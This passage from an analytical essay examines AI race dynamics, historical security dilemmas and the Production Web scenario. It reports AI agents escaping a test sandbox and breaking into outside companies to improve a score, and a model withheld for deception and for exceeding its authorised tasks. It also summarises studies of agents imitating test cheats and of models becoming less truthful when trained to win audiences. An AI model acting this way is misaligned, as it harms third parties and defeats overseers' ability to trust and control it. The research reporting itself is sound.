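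Patterns found after the original predictions failed need a new experiment to confirm them. The copying may also be weaker than it looks. Each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so two players who became aggressive early can seem to copy each other in every later round.

Even a confirmed result would be limited evidence about a shared catastrophe. The experiment reproduces the contest for a prize but leaves out the harm to others, since a reckless player endangers only their own winnings. If recklessness could harm everyone, people might hold back, or they might decide that caution is pointless because the rival will cause the disaster anyway, as in Tan's model. Two players who both choose Unsafe also earn more per round than two who both choose Safe (2 units each rather than 1), whereas the drip-bag firms were worse off once both had cut their stock. Finally, the game has only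 two players, as do several of the formal models.

### Language models in the same race

In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race and compared them with the human participants.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
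| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The people and models all faced the same payoffs, so incentives alone did not determine how they played. People's choices spanned nearly the whole range, while most models each kept to a narrow part of it.

The players differed in what they responded to, which the averages do not show. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. This is close to the theory, in which a simulated population where successful strategies spread goes from 98 per cent Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 60 per cent to 2 per cent at a maximum risk of 90 per cent. The human players showed no such drop. The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for people and Claude Sonnet 5, but it hardly mattered for GPT-5-nano.

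A short description of the company's executive in the prompt had a much larger effect. Changing it from the most cautious version to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If firms ever let such models make competitive decisions, the instructions might matter as much as the incentives.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. The danger did not rise steadily with the number of players. But the payoffs also changed with the size of the group, so these races are a poor test of the prediction from Armstrong's model that extra teams usually increase the danger.

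It is uncertain whether the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model that was not among them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. The seven may do better, but until someone tests them in the same way, their choices are better read as responses to a particular prompt than as strategy.

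### Anthropic drops a promise

AI companies face the kind of shared danger that the experiment left out, though nobody can rerun their decisions with one condition changed. One of the most revealing decisions came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2023 it had adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised to have certain safeguards in place if a model reached certain capabilities. The safeguards were meant to be requirements for launching and even training new models. If Anthropic had reached a capability threshold without them, it would have had to stop, whatever its rivals were doing.

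On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a third version that removed this commitment to stop alone. The new policy separates the measures the company will take regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds risk reports every three to six months and a published safety roadmap with nonbinding goals.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the case for asking others to act was weak. Second, politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety had stalled. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards by itself. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need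 help from national security agencies.

A lower estimate of the danger is a poor explanation for Anthropic's decision to weaken the policy. The company did not claim that the danger had fallen. It wrote that its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Government pressure is also a weak explanation, because Anthropic complained of an anti-regulatory climate in its announcement but mentioned no official demand to weaken the policy.

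Anthropic's third reason depends on competition, although the company presents it as a practical obstacle. A company that cannot build a safeguard can still keep its promise by stopping. Stopping seems unreasonable mainly because others would continue. Competitors would take the market or, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei later argued, AI would be left to authoritarian states. It is impossible to tell from the announcement how much money influenced the decision, because a company that cared only about profit could have published much the same text.

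### Rivals call for a common pace

Five months later, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies publicly described the same problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. As Fortune (2026) reported, the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary, so the signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

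The statement appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents broke into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to improve their score on a security test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause its training.

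The signatories know the industry from inside, and the position they describe resembles the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms will pace themselves only if they expect others to. Their account also suits their employers, because a company that cannot slow down alone has an excuse to carry on. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

In September Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because a more capable group of agents behaving like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries then agree on common limits, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed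 to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI replied in agreement within 24 hours. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. But public agreement requires little sacrifice, and financial pressure discouraged restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI stocks fell that week. Altman did say that OpenAI would delay its listing because of safety concerns, which is a costlier signal than a message of support.

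### Whether pacing protects the leaders

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects that Amodei, who proposed the remedy, runs a company that was winning the race and about to sell shares. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties, and that no similar penalties back evaluators whom a company invites in.

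The plan is partly consistent with self-interest. If everyone slows down together, the leader keeps its lead, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". But companies behind Anthropic also supported him, and they would gain nothing from keeping Anthropic ahead. Self-interest is a more plausible motive if all the large companies are protecting themselves from newcomers.

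The effect on smaller firms would depend on the form of the rule. A limit on how fast the most advanced systems improve would give smaller rivals time to catch up, while expensive audits for every developer would be hardest on firms with little money. Amodei's proposals refer to "frontier" companies throughout, which suggests the first kind of rule, although lawmakers could extend them to other developers. A plan can also serve its author's interests and reduce a danger. In the previous section's models, a plan has to do both, because rivals keep an agreement only when doing so serves their interests.

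### Voluntary commitments with dates

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI generally). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed it, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Its voluntary commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

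The accord originally contained no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies agreed to in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards should be in place, and each company aims to have held a meeting of independent board members to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

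One problem in the formal models is that firms can't see whether their rivals are holding back. Audits could help with this, but only if the results reach rivals or the public and firms have agreed on a pace for auditors to check. The accord sets no pace and has no penalties. It also leaves out Chinese developers, whose progress is one of the main reasons American companies and officials give for not slowing down.

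### Companies that compete on safety

A company may hold back a finished model over safety concerns despite competition. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

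Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models that month "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

These are real counterexamples, but they come from an easy case. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so there were both commercial and safety reasons for the decision. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that endangered other people.

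Amodei thinks that companies can be made to compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to say so to the companies they had turned down. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice, and he mentions a similar effect with customers. This is one chief executive's account of his own success, but some outside evidence supports it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly like Anthropic's within months of its 2023 policy, and OpenAI promised to match the embedded evaluators within days. In the race experiment, players were also more likely to switch to Safe after a rival had chosen it.

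Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by staying near the front, Anthropic draws others into racing to match both its safeguards and its speed. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how good the safeguards are, and Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's best efforts "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits that leading makes a company's example more powerful but also speeds up the whole field.

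In late November Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company would wait 14 days before using a new top model to improve the next one, and would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. This counts against reading the February change as the end of unilateral restraint. But Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted. Anthropic's wait is probably shorter partly because its rivals weren't committed to waiting too, although a first proposal for a law may also leave room for bargaining.

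Investors seemed untroubled. Anthropic was publicly traded by then, and its share price was up about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not fit the fear that investors punish every sign of caution.

### Where to draw the line

The most specific proposal for a shared limit came from OpenAI. In an essay of 22 November 2026, Pachocki suggested that companies agree on capability levels that none would pass until its methods for monitoring AI behaviour reached a definite milestone. He proposed measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model that has finished the first stage of training predicts the next fragment of text, with lower scores being better. According to OpenAI, the logarithm of perplexity (the "loss") was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about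 0.76.

Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They also defended competition because it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. They argued that a common limit would have to preserve some of those benefits, and that allowing a single company to develop AI slowly and alone would bring its own dangers. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

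Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss is an incomplete basis for a limit. Loss reflects only the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers, which can make the model much more capable without changing the loss. In an example the Rupture Brief takes from Kaplan's data, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a broader index of capability.

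Companies that had agreed to limit only the first stage would therefore have a reason to work harder on the second, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each company also calculates its loss on its own private code, so a figure of 0.76 at OpenAI has no known equivalent at Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check either figure. Kaplan's proposals include having evaluators work inside the companies. The two OpenAI essays do not propose any outside checks.

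### How experts rate competition

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts placed competitive dynamics among the most severe AI risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which organisers ask experts for their ratings, show them how the group answered and let them reconsider. Its result adds a broader range of opinion to the evidence from one small game and a handful of companies, and shows that worry about racing extends well beyond the economists who build race models and the executives who might gain from a slowdown.

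The ratings cannot establish how likely a catastrophe is. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to check the experts' judgement against, and many of the experts have probably read the same papers. Showing them the group's answers can also bring their ratings closer together without giving them new facts.

Competition also overlaps with the other risks that the experts rated, since criminals might misuse a model that a company had rushed out. A high rating therefore does not show how much damage slowing the race would prevent. It also does not help a government choose between compulsory audits and a limit on how fast companies develop AI, since both address the same risk.

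## Political and social races

AI companies race for a prize, but two governments can end up in a race even when neither wants anything the other has, because each fears what the other might do. In 1903 a British army memorandum discussed whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Russia built, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the two lines would cancel out, and Britain would have wasted its money but would be no less safe. The author therefore favoured building, and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

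The political scientist Robert Jervis cites this memorandum in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), a classic account of the problem. The dilemma is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. But before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a large fleet, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right, but they often overlooked the threat that their own navy posed to Germany.

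Governments make the dilemma worse when they don't notice it. A government that knows its own intentions are peaceful tends to assume that everyone else knows this too, so it takes any objection to its weapons as a sign of hostile plans. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told senators that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when no man pursues.

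In the drip-bag example, each firm gained by cutting its stock, whatever its rival did. Jervis also describes a milder case, in which every state's first choice is for all of them to disarm, but each fears being the only one without weapons. Trust could solve that problem, as it could for AI firms that will slow down only if others do. But even a government trusted today cannot bind its successors.

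### When arming is most dangerous

The severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its land or to protect one's own. When defence has the advantage, an arms race can fade out. In an invented example, one country spends £100 million on new forces, its rival offsets them for £50 million, the first country offsets those for £25 million, and so on, until the race ends at about £200 million in total. When offence has the advantage, offsetting each £100 million might take £150 million, so every response is larger than the last. An offensive advantage also benefits whichever side strikes first in a crisis.

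The other variable is whether states can tell each other's offensive forces from defensive ones. When Jervis was writing, a missile in a silo could destroy a city in retaliation or the enemy's missiles in a surprise attack. Missiles on submarines were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they were of little use against other submarines. Two countries that relied on submarine missiles could each build as many as they liked without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

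Together, the two variables give four situations:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | The most dangerous case. Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | The dilemma remains, but states can usually all be fairly safe. Jervis thinks most of history was like this. |
| **They can be told apart** | Peaceful states can avoid alarming each other, but aggression may pay. An aggressor's weapons give some warning. | The safest case. States can protect themselves without threatening anyone. |

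Bostrom's "safe first strike", in which an attacker could destroy its rival without suffering retaliation, is an extreme version of the top-left case.

Leaders' beliefs matter as much as their weapons. Jervis thinks the 1950s would have been more dangerous if American and Soviet leaders had realised how vulnerable their bombers and missiles were, because each side would have felt more pressure to strike first.

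Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defence has the advantage, every state adopts defensive forces, so having them does little to prove that a state is peaceful. To prove it, a state would have to make large concessions. On this view, the bottom-right case may prevent wars but still leave states suspicious of each other.

AI probably belongs in the top row. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. Scholars disagree about whether AI favours attackers. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect submarines and mobile missile launchers from AI tracking. Rendall and colleagues reply that even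 an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to shoot in a crisis.

### July 1914

Jervis's closest match for the most dangerous case is Europe before the First World War. Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary, and Russia with France. Britain had looser understandings with both France and Russia. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, shot dead the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and wanted to crush it, and in early July Germany promised its full support. The main decisions then followed quickly:

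- **28 July:** Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, which had accepted most but not all of an Austrian ultimatum.
- **30 July:** Russia, which backed Serbia, ordered its whole army to mobilise. The tsar had wanted to mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone, but his generals warned that this would wreck the timetable for full mobilisation if Germany joined in.
- **1 August:** Germany declared war on Russia. Its war plan was to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia's slower army was ready, so every day of Russian preparation made the plan less likely to work.
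- **3 August:** Germany declared war on France, because the plan required an attack in the west first. Two days earlier the Kaiser had hoped that France might stay out and asked for the army to go east instead. His army chief, Helmuth von Moltke, answered that it could not be done.
- **4 August:** German troops entered Belgium on their way to France. Britain had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality and declared war the same day.

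Alliances drew more countries into the quarrel, and railway timetables made it escalate faster. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain, the interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The German plan left the least time to reconsider, because it required troops to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days. German mobilisation therefore practically meant war, whereas Russia's army could mobilise and then wait at the border.

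The fear of moving second was based on a mistake. Trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, but most leaders expected a war like those Prussia had won quickly and easily in the 1860s and 1870s. Jervis argues that if governments had known how strong the defenders' advantage was, they would have sent their troops to their own trenches, which would have threatened nobody. At sea, by contrast, everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns made it hard to attack a fleet in port, and each navy began the war by preparing to defend itself.

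The alliances and the belief in attack made war more likely but not certain. Both had existed for years, and the great powers had still avoided war in several earlier crises. Jervis admits that his theory can't easily explain that.

### Whether anyone wanted the war

Historians still disagree about how deliberate the First World War was. In 1961 the German historian Fritz Fischer argued in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* that German leaders had urged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia and knowingly accepted the risk of war with Russia and France. He pointed to a list of sweeping war aims that the German chancellor approved in September 1914. He later argued that Germany's leaders had been set on such a war since a meeting in December 1912, a case that the historian John Röhl developed. Critics reply that the list dates from after the war began and that the meeting led to few practical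 preparations.

Other historians think German leaders took a calculated risk. On this account, the leaders hoped for a short war in the Balkans and thought Russia might back down. If it didn't, they preferred to fight in 1914 rather than around 1917, when Russia would have finished a large rearmament programme.

Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility more widely. Clark stresses the links between Serbian officers and the assassins, Russia's early mobilisation and France's encouragement of Russia, and he calls the outbreak of war a tragedy rather than a crime. Leaders in each capital thought circumstances had forced them to act but that their opponents were free to choose peace. Clark's critics object that this plays down the role of the two governments that did most to start the crisis, those in Vienna and Berlin.

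If Clark is right, 1914 is a good example of a catastrophe that no one intended, although he does not think the war was inevitable. If Fischer's later argument is right, the German government chose a European war and more cautious leaders in Berlin would probably have prevented it, which makes 1914 a poor example.

The calculated-risk account falls in between. More cautious leaders might have refused the gamble, but they would still have faced the same generals and the same forecasts of Russian strength. Jervis thinks it is partly misleading to ask whether Germany wanted to expand or only to protect its position, because war looked like the best way to do either while leaders believed that attack had the advantage.

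This middle account seems the most plausible, and it makes 1914 an example of recklessness in a dangerous situation. Austria-Hungary's leaders wanted a war with Serbia, but not one that lasted four years, killed at least nine million soldiers and destroyed their own empire.

### A war that starts by itself

The leaders of 1914 had 37 days between the murder in Sarajevo and Britain's declaration of war. In that time they could exchange telegrams, and the tsar cancelled one order for full mobilisation before giving it again. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines a "flash war" that leaves no such time. Two countries each build AI to watch the other's weapons, and each threatens devastating retaliation to deter an attack. In one version, the retaliation is automatic. A detection system malfunctions, and the resulting war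 kills everyone.

In a second version, people watch the system's output, but they have public orders to retaliate if it reports an attack. The system malfunctions and gives them false information, and the result is the same. A person at the controls therefore adds little safety without the time, information and authority to override the system. Critch accepts that more reliable detectors would help, but he argues that the underlying danger comes from two countries deterring threats with threats, and that slower wars give peacemakers more chances to step in.

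Competition could push countries towards autonomous weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". If two rivals both take this position, a false report that one has started using such weapons could be enough to lead both to adopt them.

Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race could lead governments to hand over nuclear launch decisions too. They treat the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system for retaliating after the country's leaders had been killed, as a precedent. Soviet officials discussed making it fully automatic in the 1980s, but *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated that way.

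### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow received a warning that the United States had launched a missile, followed by reports of several more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, knew an American attack was supposed to involve hundreds of missiles, and neither telescopes nor radar had confirmed the reported launches. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) recounts that he was not certain but told his commanders the alarm was false.

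The false alarm came at a bad time. Three weeks earlier, Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The United States was also about to deploy new missiles in Europe in response to Soviet missiles there (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*).

Podvig doubts that the individual on duty mattered as much as Petrov's reputation as the man who saved the world suggests. "Nobody would've pressed the button," Podvig told Korducki. Petrov's centre was several levels below anyone who could order a launch, and the Soviet procedure had two stages. After a confirmed alarm, the leadership could issue a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. The general staff would then wait for further proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

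The Soviet Union could wait because it could retaliate even if most of its missiles were destroyed. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Races tend to remove this kind of spare capacity.

If Podvig is right, avoiding a catastrophe probably did not depend on Petrov alone. Another officer might have confirmed the alarm, but people higher up would have had several chances to catch the mistake. Podvig's evidence is limited because few Soviet documents about such incidents exist and he relies heavily on memoirs and interviews. Nobody can be sure how leaders, who were frightened that autumn, would have treated a confirmed alarm.

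Petrov's case is therefore weaker evidence than people often assume that one brave person can stop a dangerous process. It also counts against the view that such a process will continue regardless of who is involved. In the late 1960s a Soviet commission considered launching on warning and recommended waiting out an attack instead. Its members may have mattered more than Petrov did, because they helped decide how much time later decision-makers would have. Their choice was also partly constrained, because Soviet radar could not have detected missiles early enough to make launching on warning practical.

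This was another example of the security dilemma. Soviet leaders never tried to explain their cautious procedure to the United States, which thought the new Soviet missiles were meant for a first strike. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union had neither the capability nor a plan for one. Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear doctrine has explicitly allowed a launch based on warning data alone. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to leave attackers uncertain and that the basic procedure has probably not changed.

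### Competing for rank

People also race for things that only some of them can have. The economist Robert Frank calls this positional competition, because the value of what people buy depends on how it compares with what others have. For example, parents bid for houses near the best schools. If every family in a town borrows an extra £50,000 to bid for these houses, most children end up in the same schools they would have attended anyway, and every family has more debt. Frank compares this to an arms race.

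The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known example in a 1973 essay. Ice hockey players went without helmets even though they knew the danger, and one said that he didn't wear one because the other players didn't. A player without a helmet might see and hear slightly better than his opponents, or avoid looking timid, but the advantage disappears when everyone goes without. Players could therefore sensibly vote to require helmets even if they wouldn't wear one when others didn't. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players in 1979.

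The hockey league could solve the problem because it had authority over every team, but no institution has such authority over states. The players also mostly endangered themselves. Races for rank usually waste money or effort and rarely threaten outsiders. But competition for attention and votes is also a race for rank, since a candidate gains votes at a rival's expense, and the methods that win attention and votes can harm people who are not competing.

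### Training language models to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling a product, campaigning for a candidate and posting about a news story. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people, played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message and, in a second method, on the audience's reasons as well. Another model checked the resulting messages for harmful content, and human evaluators validated its judgements.

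The table shows the results of the second method. The win rate is how often the trained model beat its untrained version, so 50 per cent would mean no improvement.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Type of falsehood | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | False product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | False product claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
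| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Populist language in campaign messages also rose, from 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama.

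The paper's summary makes the effect sound larger. It reports a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media, which is the rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of Qwen's posts, and leaves out the fall for Llama. It also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from two different training runs. Lying did not always increase sales, since Qwen made more false claims about products after training but sold almost no more.

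People preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. But the simulated audience could not check claims and faced no consequences from a bad purchase. Real sellers can lose customers or be sued, which may discourage some lies. The model also competed only against its own messages, so El and Zou measured the effect of training for an audience's approval, rather than how rivals respond to each other. A company with no competitors could train its model the same way, although it would have less reason to.

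### Cheating that spreads among teammates

Standards can also fall without a race. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which AI agents worked on programming problems, mostly in teams. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. In most experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, which usually showed whether the system had accepted it.

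After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of agents cheated too, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work. Those figures come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna, which Vaid used for most of the experiments.

Catching the cheats had a limited effect. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Timing mattered more, since after an honest teammate's warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did if the system had already accepted it.

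Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but only to 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. On the next problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

These agents were teammates and none gained by beating another, so the results show imitation rather than a race, though imitation could make a race worse. By the replacement test, much of this risk came from the particular model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so a company could not rely on one developer's models to be honest in every setting.

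### How the races feed one another

The link between commercial and national races is fairly well documented. Americans often invoke Chinese progress, and in 2024 a commission set up by the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches human abilities. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States could provoke the race it fears. That would be a security dilemma, but the forecast depends on reading Chinese intentions correctly.

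The next step in the argument, from an AI race to automated nuclear launches, is conjecture. Work's remark shows that military planners feel pressure to match a rival's speed, but he was talking about autonomous weapons in general, and several governments have said they will keep people in control of nuclear weapons.

Competition for votes might also make arms races harder to stop. This would start with campaigns dividing voters more deeply. El and Zou found slightly more populist language in messages from models trained to win votes, but they did not test whether such messages make real voters more hostile to the other party.

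The second step is that divided politicians find it harder to approve limits on weapons. In the United States a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, which one party alone rarely has. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a treaty banning all nuclear tests, with only four Republicans in favour. It is uncertain how much the party split affected the outcome, because opponents also doubted that anyone could detect small secret tests. It is even more doubtful that the vote sped up an arms race, because the United States had stopped testing in 1992 and did not start again after the treaty failed.

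## Why the process continues when its participants change

When a president loses an election or a chief executive resigns, the successor usually faces the same rivals. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch calls a process that survives such changes a "robust agent-agnostic process" and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because, if one person gets distracted, the rest keep going and that person hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead without changing where the group ends up.

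When a group is walking to a restaurant, persuading everyone to eat elsewhere may be easier than keeping one person away. Critch thinks the same may be true of some dangers from AI. Fixing or shutting down one company's system might not stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the rules for every company. Even if replacing one participant lowers a risk, the risk might rise again because the process pulls participants back, as the group does with a walker who falls behind. Such processes can also do good. Critch supports a proposed market in AI regulation, which he sees as a process of this kind that would protect society.

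### The Production Web

In Critch's main story, several companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Firms that use it decide faster and negotiate better, so the others must adopt it or fall behind. The most automated firms, in industries such as construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another, until together they can operate without any outside company. Critch calls this network the "Production Web". It sells people many cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that it harms consumers. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content.

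By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the network for basic needs and cannot shut it down. The companies then use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch tells the story four times with different details:

| Version | What is different |
|---|---|
| Management first | Software replaces managers before engineers. Companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies. |
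| Engineering first | Software replaces engineers first, and one company later uses it to build an automated manager. |
| Banks adapt | Banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries loosen their rules to attract companies, and stricter countries follow or lose importance. |
| Automated traders | Programs that make deals in a new digital currency spread within months. Factories that build more factories begin to cover the Earth in the second year. |

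In each version of Critch's story, companies automate more, people control less, and the ending is the same. The versions illustrate the idea well but do not test it, because Critch chose each ending.

### Competition as a control loop

A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets too cold, whether the cold came from an open window or a frost. Critch suggests looking for a similar control loop behind any process that keeps recovering from interference. In the Production Web, that loop is the competitive pressure to produce.

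When a firm falls behind on price, speed or profit, customers switch to cheaper rivals, investors move their money to companies with higher returns, and staff leave for employers that can pay more. The firm then has to catch up or shrink. But the market does not penalise a company whose managers no longer understand its decisions, unless customers, investors or the law make that expensive.

Real markets put less pressure on firms than the market in Critch's stories does. A review posted under the stories objects that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can turn against a change. Chad Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity range makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom, yet both stay in business. A cautious firm may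 therefore last for years. An AI developer that needs new money every year to build data centres probably has less freedom than a manufacturer that has already paid for its factory.

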